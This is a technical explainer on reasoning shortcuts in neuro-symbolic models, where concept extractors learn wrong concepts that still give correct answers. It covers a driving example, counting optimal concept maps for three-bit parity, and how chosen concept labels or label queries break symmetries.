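# Concept labels as a defence against reasoning shortcuts in neuro-symbolic models

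## How a neuro-symbolic model learns wrong concepts, and what a concept label changes

A neuro-symbolic model joins a neural network to explicit rules. The network turns raw input, such as a photograph, into named properties, and the rules derive an answer from those properties. Researchers have proposed such models for driving, medicine and other settings where mistakes can do serious harm, because a person can check the rules in advance and see afterwards which properties produced an answer.

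All of this depends on the names being right. If the property called "red light" switches on for something else, the model's answer can still be correct, but its explanation is false and nobody can safely reuse the property for another purpose. Training on correct answers alone often does not rule this out. The most direct remedy is to have people annotate some of the properties. That costs money, so it matters how many annotations are enough and where to use them.

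### A car that stops for the wrong reason

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), an overview of the field, uses a driving example to explain the problem. It simplifies BDD-OIA, a collection of annotated driving scenes, to three yes-or-no properties of a dashcam image: whether it shows a green light, a red light or a pedestrian. The only rule is that the car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and otherwise it may go.

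Each of the three properties is a *concept*. The neural network that predicts them is the *concept extractor*, and the extractor and the rule together make up a *neuro-symbolic predictor*. Each training image comes with a *task label*, which is the correct action, stop or go. A *concept label* would record, for example, whether the image contains a red light. Most training sets have no concept labels, so the network has to learn all three concepts from the task labels.

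Now suppose the network outputs "red light" whenever there is a pedestrian, and "pedestrian" whenever there is a red light. For an image with only a pedestrian, the rule receives "red light" and returns stop, which is correct. For an image with only a red light, it receives "pedestrian" and again returns stop. It also returns the correct action for images with both or neither. The car therefore always acts correctly, even though two of its three concepts are wrong. This is a *reasoning shortcut*, a way of assigning concepts that gives optimal task predictions but differs from the intended meaning.

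The swap doesn't affect the car's decisions as long as the rule stays the same, but it makes the explanations wrong, because the car stops for a pedestrian and gives a red light as the reason. The decisions can also go wrong if someone reuses the trained extractor in an ambulance, with a new rule that in an emergency the vehicle may proceed if no pedestrian is on the street. When there is a pedestrian and the light is not red, the extractor outputs "red light, no pedestrian", and the ambulance drives on. When the light is red and the street is empty, the extractor outputs "pedestrian", and the new rule doesn't let the ambulance through.

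### The concept map

A little notation makes it possible to say exactly which wrong concepts can survive training. Write $g$ for the true concept values of an image, in the order green light, red light, pedestrian. An image with a pedestrian and no traffic lights has $g = (0,0,1)$. The *concept map* $\alpha$ takes the true values $g$ to the values that the network predicts for images of that kind. Write $\beta$ for the rules, so that $\beta(g)$ is the correct answer. The *support* is the set of combinations $g$ that occur in the training data. The predictor fits every task label exactly when

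$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \quad \text{for every } g \text{ in the support.}$$

The rules must give the same answer for the predicted concepts as for the true ones on every combination of concepts in the training data. The identity map, $\alpha(g) = g$, always meets this condition and is the intended solution. Any other map that meets it is a shortcut, including maps that are right on every combination in the training data and wrong only on combinations that never occurred there.

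The swap exchanges the second and third entries of $g$. It leaves the rules satisfied because "red light or pedestrian" and "pedestrian or red light" are the same condition. A rearrangement of concept values that leaves all rules satisfied on the training data is called a *symmetry*. This symmetry holds for all eight combinations of the three concepts, so collecting more images with task labels cannot rule out the swap.

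Marconato, Vergari and colleagues gave the first formal account of the problem in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023). They defined a shortcut as a concept distribution that reaches the maximal likelihood on the training set without matching the true concepts. Reaching the maximum distinguishes a shortcut from an ordinary error, which better training or more examples can repair. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) points out that gradient-based training cannot move a network off a shortcut, because the network already has the best possible loss.

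### Three architectures with the same shortcuts

Could a better way of attaching the rules to the network avoid all this? Most of the experiments on shortcuts use one of three designs:

- DeepProbLog gives each answer the total probability of all the concept combinations from which the rules derive it, and training maximises the probability of the correct answer.
- The Semantic Loss leaves the answer to a neural network and adds a training penalty, which grows with the probability that the extractor puts on concept combinations that conflict with the rules and the correct answer.
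- Logic Tensor Networks translate the rules into fuzzy logic, in which truth is a number between 0 and 1, and training raises the degree to which the predicted concepts and the correct answer satisfy the rules.

These three designs behave differently when the extractor is unsure, but they all agree with ordinary logic when it outputs definite concept values. Marconato and colleagues proved in 2023 that the designs therefore share every shortcut that consists of definite values, including the car's swap.

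A network can also hedge by spreading its probability over several combinations. For DeepProbLog and the Semantic Loss, the same paper shows that every hedged optimum is a mixture of definite ones if the image determines the concepts and the concepts determine the answer. Removing all the definite shortcuts then removes the hedged ones too. The 2026 overview extends this result to Logic Tensor Networks with suitable fuzzy operators. This is why most of the theory needs to count only definite maps.

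When shortcuts are possible, networks usually learn them, although training could in principle find the identity mapping instead. In the 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues trained predictors to add two handwritten digits, with every pair of digits present in the training data. For each architecture, they collected 30 runs that fitted the task almost perfectly and checked which concepts the networks had learned. They found shortcuts in 96.7% of the DeepProbLog runs, 82.9% of the Semantic Loss runs and all of the Logic Tensor Networks runs. When they made the network read each digit separately, the figure fell to zero for all three.

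### Four causes

The condition on $\alpha$ depends on four things, and each can allow shortcuts. The first is the *rules*. If every combination of concepts led to a different answer, the task labels would determine the concepts, but "or" gives three combinations the same answer. The second is the *data*, because the condition applies only on the support of the training data. If every pedestrian in the training images appeared with a red light, a network could ignore pedestrians. The third is the *training objective*, which determines which maps are optimal. Adding a term that penalises wrong concepts rules out some maps that would otherwise be optimal. The fourth is the *architecture*, which limits the maps the network can represent. A *disentangled extractor*, which predicts each concept only from its own part of the input, cannot turn a pedestrian into a red light, because it never uses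 the pedestrian's pixels to predict the light. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, add that how designers couple the rules to the network also makes a large difference in practice.

Concept labels work through the training objective.

### The concept loss

The usual way to use concept labels is to add a cross-entropy term to the task loss. For an image $x$ with task label $y$ and labels on a set $I$ of its concepts, the loss becomes

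$$-\log p(y \mid x) \;-\; \sum_{i \in I} \log p(C_i = g_i \mid x),$$

where $C_i$ is the predicted value of concept $i$ and $g_i$ its true value. The first term is the task loss. The second is the *concept loss*, and it is small only when the network gives high probability to the labelled values.

Suppose an image shows a pedestrian and no red light, and a network outputs a probability of 0.9 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian". DeepProbLog adds the probabilities of the three combinations that lead to stop: $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.92$. A second network that outputs 0.2 for "red light" and 0.9 for "pedestrian" also gets 0.92. The task loss is about 0.08 for both, although the first network has the concepts backwards. If the label "no red light" is added, the concept loss is $-\log 0.1 \approx 2.30$ for the first network and $-\log 0.8 \approx 0.22$ for the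 second, so training now favours the second network.

In terms of maps, the effect is simple. Let $S$ be the set of combinations for which annotators labelled the concepts in $I$. Marconato and colleagues showed that a map minimises the concept loss exactly when

$$\alpha_i(g) = g_i \quad \text{for every } g \text{ in } S \text{ and every } i \text{ in } I.$$

The concept loss rules out every map that gets a labelled concept wrong on a labelled combination, and no others. If the labels cover every concept on every possible combination, only the identity map remains, and the rules are no longer needed to determine the concepts. The number of combinations to label for this guarantee grows exponentially with the number of concepts. In the worst case, all of them must be labelled. According to the 2026 overview, a sufficiently flexible extractor can fit every labelled combination and still get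 the others wrong.

### Which labels exclude the swap

Most tasks are some way from the worst case, and in those tasks it matters a great deal which concepts are labelled. In the car example, labels on green lights don't rule out the swap, because the swapped network predicts green lights correctly. Its predictions match every such label, however many annotators supply.

Labels on an image that contains both a pedestrian and a red light do not rule out the swapped network either. Both concepts are present, so swapping them changes nothing, and the network matches even a *dense annotation*, which labels every concept in the image. The label "no red light" on an image with only a pedestrian does rule out the swapped network, because that network outputs "red light" there. A label that contradicts at least one of the remaining shortcuts is a *symmetry-breaking label*.

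The swap has company, though. The 2026 overview also describes maps that merge the two concepts. One outputs "red light" alone whenever either a red light or a pedestrian is present, and another outputs "pedestrian" alone in the same cases. Checking each label against each map gives this picture:

| Concept label | Swap | Always "red light" | Always "pedestrian" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green light, on any image | survives | survives | survives |
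| "Red light", on an image with both | survives | survives | excluded |
| "Pedestrian", on an image with both | survives | excluded | survives |
| "No red light", on a pedestrian-only image | excluded | excluded | survives |
| "Red light", on an image with only a red light | excluded | survives | excluded |

No single label in the table excludes all three maps, but the last two together do. Even so, a flexible network can satisfy both of those labels and still output only "red light" when a red light and a pedestrian appear together. In the ambulance, that network would miss exactly the pedestrians who are crossing in front of a red light. Labelling "pedestrian" on an image with both removes this shortcut, although the same label did not help exclude the swap. The value of a label therefore depends on which shortcuts remain when the annotator supplies it.

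How much a concept label helps also depends on the rule. If we ignore green lights, there are four combinations of red light and pedestrian, and the car must stop in three of them. A map can send each of those three to any of the three without changing the answer, so there are $3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$ maps, 26 of them shortcuts. On an image with only a pedestrian, the label "pedestrian" leaves 18 maps, because the network may still output a red light as well. The label "no red light" on the same image leaves only 9, because a pedestrian is then the only possible reason to stop and the rule determines the second concept.

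If the car had a disentangled extractor, which is less flexible, and its training data covered all four combinations of these two concepts, the identity would be the only map left, and the car would need no labels for them. Disentanglement is hard to achieve with real dashcam images. According to Marconato and colleagues, it requires either hand-drawn boxes around the objects, which data sets seldom include, or object-detection software, which introduces its own errors.

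### What counts as one label

Any answer to "how many labels?" needs a unit, and studies of shortcuts use at least three.

The dense annotation described above labels **all concepts of one example**. In the simplified car, that means three values. In the full driving data, an annotator has to answer 21 questions about a single frame, one for each concept.

A concept label can cover a single concept of a single example, such as "no red light" on one particular image. The concept loss accepts such a label unchanged, since the set $I$ can contain just one concept. Some experiments label more than this at a time, but less than dense annotation would. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), for instance, describes a test that adds concept labels one object at a time to images of geometric shapes.

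In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) treat the network as a fixed list of outputs and ask which concept each output stands for. Their "label query" returns the intended concept for one chosen output, and the answer holds for every input. In the car example, a query might select the output that switches on for pedestrians. The reply, "pedestrian", ends the swap in all images.

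These units give very different counts even for three concepts. Annotating every combination in the car example takes 8 dense annotations, or 24 labels on single concepts. In the third unit, one query about the right symbol is enough.

Much of that saving comes from assuming that assignments are one-to-one, so that each output has exactly one meaning and no two outputs share one. Takemura and colleagues mostly restrict their analysis to this case, which excludes the merging maps as well as any network that handles pedestrians correctly on empty roads and wrongly at red lights. An annotator who labels a real image cannot assume this. The label fixes the meaning of a symbol everywhere only if the network treats all images of that concept alike. That is reasonable to hope for when one small network classifies each digit separately, but much less so when a large network processes a whole street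 scene.

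## Three-bit parity: counting the shortcuts that each label removes

The extractor determines whether a label on one image also fixes the concepts for other images. Three-bit parity is a small enough task to work this out exactly. The input is three bits, $g = (g_1, g_2, g_3)$, which are the concepts. The task label is their *parity*, $y = g_1 \oplus g_2 \oplus g_3$, where $\oplus$ means "exclusive or". The parity is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1 and 0 otherwise.

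If the training data contains all eight combinations of bits, each with its correct answer, missing data and noise cannot cause any shortcuts. Parity still has many shortcuts, because flipping any two bits leaves the answer unchanged. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, counted them and asked how many concept labels it would take to remove them.

### Counting the optimal maps

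Let $S_y$ be the set of combinations that yield the answer $y$. For parity, each answer has four:

$$S_0 = \{000, 011, 101, 110\}, \qquad S_1 = \{001, 010, 100, 111\}.$$

A concept map $\alpha$ fits every task label exactly when it sends each combination to one with the same parity. It can send each of 000, 011, 101 and 110 to any of the four members of $S_0$, which gives $4^4$ possibilities. There are another $4^4$ for $S_1$, so $4^4 \times 4^4 = 65{,}536$ maps fit the task labels. One of them is the identity and the other 65,535 are shortcuts. There are $8^8 = 16{,}777{,}216$ maps in total, so the task labels rule out all but one in 256.

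The same reasoning works for any task whose training data covers every combination. The number of optimal maps is

$$\prod_{y} |S_y|^{|S_y|},$$

where $|S_y|$ is the number of combinations in $S_y$. An answer that only one combination can produce contributes a factor of 1 and causes no ambiguity. In the car example, with green lights left out, "go" comes from one combination and "stop" from three, which gives $1^1 \times 3^3 = 27$, the figure from the previous section.

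This product assumes an *unrestricted* extractor, one that can represent every map from combinations to combinations. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato and colleagues proved a more general counting theorem. Write $\mathcal{A}$ for the set of maps that the extractor can represent. The number of optimal maps is then

$$\sum_{\alpha \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{1}\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in the support}\},$$

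where $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The formula simply goes through the available maps and counts those that get every answer right.

Both formulas count only maps with definite outputs. For DeepProbLog on parity, nothing else needs counting. DeepProbLog predicts the bits independently, and if it gives bit $i$ a probability $p_i$ of being 1, the probability of the answer 0 is

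$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 + (1-2p_1)(1-2p_2)(1-2p_3)\bigr).$$

This reaches 0 or 1 only when every $p_i$ is 0 or 1. A model that is uncertain about even one bit is therefore uncertain about the answer and misses the optimum.

### Labels for an unrestricted extractor

Now let annotators label all three bits for some of the combinations. A dense annotation of 011 forces $\alpha(011) = 011$, where there were four options before, so it divides the number of remaining maps by four. It has no effect on the other seven combinations, because an unrestricted extractor can treat each combination separately. If $\nu_y$ is the number of labelled combinations with answer $y$, the number of maps left is

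$$\prod_{y} |S_y|^{|S_y| - \nu_y}.$$

After one annotation 16,384 maps remain, after four 256, and after seven 4. The last unlabelled combination can still map to any of the four combinations with the same parity, three of which are wrong. The eighth annotation leaves only the identity map.

Dense annotation is somewhat wasteful here, because once an annotator has labelled two bits of a combination, the parity determines the third. The task therefore needs only 16 single-bit labels instead of 24, two for each of the eight combinations. Fewer than 16 cannot rule out every shortcut, since there are $65{,}536 = 2^{16}$ maps to start with and each label at best halves the number that remain.

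Marconato and colleagues' Proposition 5 covers labels on some of the concepts for some of the combinations. It counts the maps in $\mathcal{A}$ that minimise the concept loss, which are those that get every labelled concept right on every labelled combination. The rules do not affect this count. To count the maps that fit the concept labels and the task labels together, one has to impose the condition of the counting theorem as well. For an unrestricted extractor on parity, with the same bits labelled on all eight combinations, the two counts are:

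| Bits labelled on every combination | Maps that fit the concept labels | Maps that also fit the task labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16,777,216 | 65,536 |
| One | 65,536 | 256 |
| Two | 256 | 1 |
| Three | 1 | 1 |

Labelling one bit on all eight combinations leaves 255 shortcuts, because on each combination the network can still get the other two bits right or flip them both. So labelling a single concept thoroughly isn't enough to rule out shortcuts.

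### If distinct inputs must get distinct concepts

Many of the 65,536 maps merge combinations. One of them outputs 000 for every even input and 001 for every odd one. A designer can rule out merging by training a second network to reconstruct the input from the predicted concepts, which works only if different combinations get different outputs. Each optimal map is then a reordering of $S_0$ together with a reordering of $S_1$, and there are $4! \times 4! = 576$ of these. With labels, the count becomes

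$$\prod_{y} (|S_y| - \nu_y)!$$

Labels now rule out a little more, because no other combination can take an output that belongs to a labelled one. Among the combinations that give the same answer, the first dense annotation divides the count by 4, the second by 3 and the third by 2. The fourth changes nothing, as only one output is left for the last combination. Six annotations are therefore enough if there are three for each answer. If they are split four and two, a shortcut that swaps the two unlabelled combinations remains.

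The same effect makes eight labels on single bits enough. Among the even combinations, an annotator can label bits 1 and 2 of 000, bit 1 of 011 and bit 2 of 101. The two labels on 000 fix its output. The output for 011 must begin with 0, and since 000 is taken, it can only be 011. The output for 101 must have 0 in the middle, which again leaves only 101, so 110 must map to itself. Four similar labels fix the odd combinations.

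How the number of annotations grows matters more than whether three bits need six or eight. With $k$ bits there are $2^k$ combinations, half of them for each answer. An unrestricted extractor needs dense annotations for all $2^k$, and the ban on merging reduces this only to $2^k - 2$. For ten bits the figures are 1,024 and 1,022. Marconato, Teso and Passerini concluded that the amount of concept supervision grows linearly with the number of possible concept combinations, which is exponential in the number of concepts.

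These figures show how many labels a guarantee requires in the worst case. They don't predict what training will do. A network that gets seven of the eight combinations right may well get the last one right too, but nothing in the loss requires it to.

### A separate map for each bit

The short paper suggests that well-chosen labels, combined with restrictions on the model such as disentanglement, would probably make the right concepts easier to recover. For parity, we can derive how much easier recovery would be.

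If the extractor is disentangled, with a separate network for each bit, the concept map splits into three, $\alpha(g) = (\alpha_1(g_1), \alpha_2(g_2), \alpha_3(g_3))$. Each $\alpha_i$ maps one bit to one bit, so it can only copy the bit, flip it, always output 0 or always output 1. With four options for each bit, the extractor can represent $4^3 = 64$ maps, compared with over 16 million for the unrestricted extractor.

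The constant functions cannot fit the task labels. If $\alpha_1$ always gave the same output, changing $g_1$ would change the correct answer but not the predicted one. So every bit is either copied or flipped. Flipping one or three bits reverses the predicted parity, while flipping two leaves it unchanged. Four maps therefore fit the task labels: the identity and the three that flip a pair of bits.

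A single label now excludes two of the three shortcuts. Suppose an annotator records that bit 1 is 0 in one input. A network that flips bit 1 gets it wrong in every input, so this label excludes both shortcuts that involve bit 1. The remaining shortcut flips bits 2 and 3, and a label on either of those bits, in any input, excludes it. Labels on two different bits are therefore enough, and one dense annotation of a single input includes them.

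More labels on bit 1 would not remove any more shortcuts, because the network that flips bits 2 and 3 predicts bit 1 correctly every time. The annotator's choice of concept matters here, whichever example they label. For the unrestricted extractor, the labels had to cover every example.

With $k$ bits, $2^{k-1}$ maps remain, one for each way of flipping an even number of bits. Labels on $k-1$ different bits remove all the shortcuts. For ten bits, that is nine single-bit labels, compared with 1,024 dense annotations.

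### One network for all the bits

If the three bits look alike, as handwritten zeros and ones do, a designer can use the same small network for all three. There is then one function $a$ from a bit to a bit, and $\alpha(g) = (a(g_1), a(g_2), a(g_3))$. This network can flip all three bits or none, but not exactly two. Flipping all three reverses the parity and gives wrong answers. The identity is therefore the only optimal map, and the task needs no concept labels.

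If the extractor applies the same map $a$ to each bit, two task labels are enough to determine both concept values. The label for 000 requires $a(0) \oplus a(0) \oplus a(0) = 0$, which holds only if $a(0) = 0$. Given that, the label for 001 requires $a(1) = 1$. An unrestricted extractor, by contrast, needs a label for every combination. If 111 never occurred in training, no task label would constrain its output there, and the number of optimal maps would double to 131,072.

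The result depends on the number of bits being odd. With two bits, a shared network can output 1 for every 0 and 0 for every 1 and still classify all inputs perfectly, because flipping both bits leaves the parity unchanged. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) use this example in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* to show that even a simple formula can allow shortcuts. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues count 16 optimal maps for two-bit parity with an unrestricted extractor and two with a shared one, the identity and this flip. With a shared extractor, one label on either bit rules out the flip and leaves only the identity.

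Wang, Tsamoura and Roth found a general test in 2023, which the overview restates. The test uses inputs in which every position holds the same concept value, such as 000 or 111. If the rules give a different answer for each of these inputs, a shared network that gets all the answers right also gets the concepts right. Three-bit parity passes because 000 gives 0 and 111 gives 1, but two-bit parity fails because 00 and 11 both give 0. Adding two digits also passes, since 0+0, 1+1, 2+2 and so on all have different sums.

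### What the experiment tested

Marconato and colleagues trained networks on three-bit parity in the same series of experiments as the addition of two digits. They fed the bits directly to the extractor, without images, so the correct solution was to copy the input to the output. All 90 near-perfect runs, 30 for each architecture, had learned shortcuts, whereas none had with a disentangled extractor.

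The 100% agrees with the count, since a run that picked one of the 65,536 maps at random would almost never find the identity. But the agreement is looser than it looks, because the extractor had a single hidden layer of three units, which is probably too small to represent all of the maps. It can certainly represent the identity, yet it never learned it.

How to interpret the 0% depends on which kind of disentanglement the experiment used. The main text defines it with a separate map for each concept, which on parity would leave the correct map and three shortcuts. If the runs had spread evenly over these four maps, about three quarters would have failed. The appendix, however, solves the parity equations for a single function applied to all three bits, and states that this condition held in all of these experiments. It also describes the disentangled model as a linear layer with one weight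 and one bias, which fits a single unit shared by all the bits.

So the fall from 100% to 0% confirms the derivation for a shared network, but it isn't evidence that separate networks would avoid shortcuts on parity without labels. For the addition of two digits, it makes no difference whether the network is shared. If separate maps preserve every sum, one must add a constant to every digit and the other must subtract the same constant. Because the results must stay between 0 and 9, that constant can only be zero.

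The experiment included no concept labels. The numbers of labels in this section are all derivations.

### Why both claims about labels are true

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite* calls concept supervision the only general way to be sure of avoiding shortcuts, and in the worst case this means exhaustive labels. Elsewhere a handful of labels is enough. Parity shows how both can be right about the same task, the same rule and the same data:

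| Extractor | Optimal maps | Dense annotations needed | Labels on single bits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 65,536 | 8 | 16 |
| Unrestricted, distinct outputs for distinct inputs | 576 | 6 | 8 |
| Separate map for each bit | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| One map shared by all bits | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the rows for the unrestricted, separate and shared extractors, the number of labels needed on single bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of maps, because each well-chosen label halves the number of maps left. The unrestricted extractor needs more labels only because it starts with far more maps. Takemura and colleagues prove a similar logarithmic bound for label queries in favourable cases.

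The number of labels needed therefore depends partly on the architecture. The benchmark of Bortolotti and colleagues includes the MNLogic task, which generalises parity to other logical formulas and supplies the bits as handwritten zeros and ones, joined into one image. A designer can feed the whole image to one large network, or cut it up and run the same small network on each piece. Cutting it up takes almost no effort and can save an exponential number of annotations. Marconato and colleagues recommend this kind of restriction in their overview because it transfers labels from one combination to others. Such a restriction is much harder to build in for street scenes, as explained in the previous section.

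Nobody can do these counts by hand for larger tasks. According to Marconato and colleagues, the count for a disentangled extractor has no compact formula in general. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore built a tool, countrss, that writes the conditions on $\alpha$ as a logical formula and estimates how many solutions it has. The tool assumes disentanglement because the formula for an unrestricted extractor would have far too many variables for current solvers. Unfortunately, large unrestricted networks have the most shortcuts.

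### The assumptions behind the counts

All of these counts rest on conditions that real tasks may not meet.

**The input determines the concepts.** The 2023 theory assumes that an invertible process generates each image from its concepts and from style, such as handwriting, so one can in principle recover the concepts from the image. This excludes a smudged digit that could be a 0 or a 1, and a pedestrian hidden behind a van. The theory also uses a single value of $\alpha$ for all images of a combination. The proof of Proposition 5 averages the concept loss over every image of the labelled combinations, so "eight annotations" means eight combinations, each with enough labelled images for the network to generalise to the rest. This distinction made no difference in the parity experiment, because each combination had exactly one input.

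**The concepts determine the answer.** Each combination of concept values must lead to one definite answer. This excludes both rules that permit several answers and tasks whose answer depends on something missing from the list of concepts. The counting theorem needs this condition, but Proposition 5 doesn't, because it concerns only the concept labels. Marconato and colleagues show that without the condition there can be hedged optima that are not mixtures of definite ones, and sometimes these are the only optima. Removing every definite shortcut would then not guarantee correct concepts.

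**Training reaches the optimum.** The counts assume this, because they cover only maps with the best possible loss. How much it matters if training stops short depends on the extractor. If a shared network misreads 1% of the bits at random, about 3% of its parity answers are wrong, so a low task error implies a low concept error. For other rules that pass the test of Wang and colleagues, the guarantee is weaker. As the task error shrinks, the concept error shrinks at least as fast as the $k$-th root of the task error, where $k$ is the number of positions. Leaving constants aside, with three positions a task error of one in a thousand is compatible with a concept error of one in ten. An unrestricted extractor has no such guarantee, since it can get every answer right and every concept wrong. When the loss also has a concept term, training can settle on a compromise that minimises neither term.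 This happens with even and odd digits, although two labelled digits suffice in theory.

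## Four symbols and two sums: choosing the labels that break the symmetries

Choosing labels was easy when each bit of the parity task had its own network, because any two different bits would do. It takes more thought when the rules link some concepts but not others. Takemura and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle small enough to solve completely.

A network has four outputs, or *symbols*, one for each kind of image. The images show the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the intended meanings of the symbols are, in order, (0, 1, 2, 3). The training data contains only two kinds of example, both with the task label 3. One pairs the first and last symbols, and the other pairs the two middle symbols. No two symbols may have the same meaning.

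One label here is the answer to one label query, so it gives the meaning of one symbol on every image.

### The eight solutions

The values 0 to 3 form two pairs that add up to 3, namely 0 with 3 and 1 with 2. Either pair can go to the outer symbols, and each pair can be assigned in either order, so there are $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ solutions, seven of which are shortcuts.

| Solution | Fits "first is 0" | Fits "last is 3" | Fits "second is 1" |
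|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 2, 3), intended | yes | yes | yes |
| (0, 2, 1, 3) | yes | yes | no |
| (1, 0, 3, 2) | no | no | no |
| (1, 3, 0, 2) | no | no | no |
| (2, 0, 3, 1) | no | no | no |
| (2, 3, 0, 1) | no | no | no |
| (3, 1, 2, 0) | no | no | yes |
| (3, 2, 1, 0) | no | no | no |

A label on the first symbol removes six shortcuts and leaves two solutions, the intended one and the one that swaps 1 and 2. A second label on either middle symbol leaves only the intended solution. If the second label goes on the last symbol instead, both solutions remain, because the sum already determines that symbol.

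There are six ways to choose two of the four symbols to label. The four pairs that combine an outer symbol with a middle one leave the puzzle with only one solution, but the other two pairs don't. An annotator who picks a pair at random therefore fails one time in three, even though every pair takes the same effort to label.

In their introduction, Takemura and colleagues write that the label "second is 1" reduces the eight solutions to four, but only two of the solutions they list fit that label, as in the table. Four would be correct if symbols could share a meaning, since there would then be 16 solutions without the label.

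### Why each sum needs its own label

If we connect two symbols whenever a rule mentions both, the puzzle splits into two *components*, the outer symbols and the middle symbols. Swapping the meanings of the two middle symbols in any solution gives another solution, because their sum stays the same, no other rule mentions them, and all four meanings still differ. Both solutions agree on the outer symbols, so labels on the outer symbols can't distinguish them. The same argument applies to any component that still satisfies its rules after some rearrangement of its own meanings, so each such component needs at least one label.

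Because all meanings must differ, fixing a symbol in one component does narrow the options in another a little. Once the first symbol is fixed as 0, the outer pair uses 0 and 3, so only the order of 1 and 2 remains open.

Not every separate component needs a label, though. The benchmark task MNIST-Half, which uses the digits 0 to 4, also has two components but only four kinds of equation: 0+0=0, 0+1=1, 2+3=5 and 2+4=6. The first equation has a single solution, which fixes the symbol for 0, and the second then fixes the symbol for 1. He and Li (2025) describe this kind of chain, in which one unambiguous example makes the next one unambiguous, in *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning*. The other component has no such starting point, but if all meanings differ, only 2, 3 and 4 are left for it. The two symbols that add up to 5 must then be 2 and 3 in some order. If the symbol for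 2 meant 3, the symbol for 4 would also have to mean 3 to make 6. The intended solution is therefore the only one, and the task needs no labels.

### Three symbols in a circle

In another of Takemura and colleagues' examples, one label is enough to rule out every unintended solution. Three symbols have the intended meanings (0, 1, 2), and each symbol is the previous one plus 1, modulo 3, so 2 plus 1 gives 0. The solutions are (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1). Any two of them disagree on every symbol, so labelling any one symbol leaves only the intended solution.

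If swapping two values turns one solution into another, the task has a shortcut. A designer can check for shortcuts by trying every swap, but this test can miss some. In the circle, every swap breaks a rule, yet two shortcuts remain. Takemura and colleagues prove that a task without shortcuts always passes the swap test, but a task that passes can still have shortcuts, even when the rules connect all the symbols.

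One label is enough for the circle but not for the two sums. Takemura and colleagues point out that rotations lead from each solution of the circle to every other, so breaking the rotation is enough. This can't be the whole reason, because the symmetries of the two sums also lead from the intended solution to all the others. These symmetries are the eight rearrangements of the values 0 to 3 that send pairs that add up to 3 to pairs that add up to 3.

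The difference is which symmetries remain after a label is added. Every rotation except the identity moves 0, so the label "first is 0" excludes them all. In the puzzle with two sums, the same label does not exclude the symmetry that exchanges 1 and 2, because that symmetry leaves 0 in place. When symmetries connect all the solutions, a set of labels is sufficient if and only if every symmetry except the identity moves at least one labelled value. Labelling 0 and 1 is therefore sufficient in this puzzle, but labelling 0 and 3 is not, since exchanging 1 and 2 moves neither.

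### What the remaining ambiguity costs

He and Li had already described shortcuts as a constraint-satisfaction problem. They assume that the network groups the images correctly, so that two images get the same output exactly when they show the same concept. Only the names of the groups are then undetermined, and each training example constrains them. If exactly one way of naming the groups satisfies all the constraints, He and Li call the task *learnable*, since driving the task error to zero also drives the concept error to zero. If several do, no number of task labels can determine which one is correct.

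For tasks of the second kind, they show that the expected concept error with unlimited data is at most $d/L$, where $L$ is the number of concepts and $d$ the number on which the solutions disagree. In the puzzle, the solutions disagree on all four symbols, so the bound is 1 and guarantees nothing. Labelling the first symbol lowers it to 1/2. Also labelling the last symbol leaves it at 1/2, while labelling a middle symbol instead lowers it to 0.

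The bound is loose. If all digits are equally common and the network is equally likely to learn either of the two solutions that remain after the first label, it has a one-in-two chance of learning the wrong one, which misreads half the digits. On average, it therefore misreads a quarter of them.

### How many queries a task needs

Takemura and colleagues prove lower and upper bounds on the number of label queries. Let $k$ be the number of shortcuts, so there are $k+1$ solutions, and let $r$ be the number of concept values. The learner may choose each query based on earlier answers.

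The lower bound comes from counting answers:

1. Each query has at most $r$ possible answers.
2. The first query is the same whichever solution is the intended one, and each later query depends only on the answers so far. After $q$ queries, there are at most $r^q$ different sequences of answers.
3. If two solutions lead to the same sequence, the learner cannot tell which of them is intended.
4. To be certain of finding the intended solution, whichever it is, the learner needs $r^q \ge k+1$, and therefore

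$$q \ge \lceil \log_r (k+1) \rceil.$$

For the puzzle, $\log_4 8 = 1.5$, so no strategy can guarantee success with fewer than two queries.

For the upper bound, let $\Delta$ be the set of symbols on which at least two solutions disagree. If the annotator labels every symbol in $\Delta$, any solution that fits the labels agrees with the intended one on $\Delta$. All solutions agree on every other symbol, so only the intended solution fits, and $|\Delta|$ queries are always enough.

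In the puzzle, $|\Delta| = 4$. If all meanings must differ, three queries are always enough, because three meanings leave only one value for the fourth symbol. Takemura and colleagues' remark that a bad case might need all four queries therefore applies only if symbols can share a meaning. More generally, $|\Delta| - 1$ queries are always enough when meanings must differ and there are as many symbols as values.

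The gap between the bounds can be wide. Suppose eight symbols form four pairs, and the rules determine which two values belong to each pair but not their order. There are $2^4 = 16$ solutions, so the lower bound is $\lceil \log_8 16 \rceil = 2$. But the task needs four labels, because each pair is a component that can be rearranged independently. The logarithm is a good estimate only if the answers split the remaining solutions into many small groups, and here each answer only halves them.

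### Choosing the next query

If a solver can list the solutions, the list can guide the choice of labels. Takemura and colleagues call their main procedure *uncertainty sampling*. The uncertainty lies in the list of solutions, and the procedure doesn't need a trained network:

1. For each symbol, count how many different meanings it has among the remaining solutions.
2. Query the symbol with the highest count.
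3. Delete every solution that contradicts the answer, and repeat until one solution is left.

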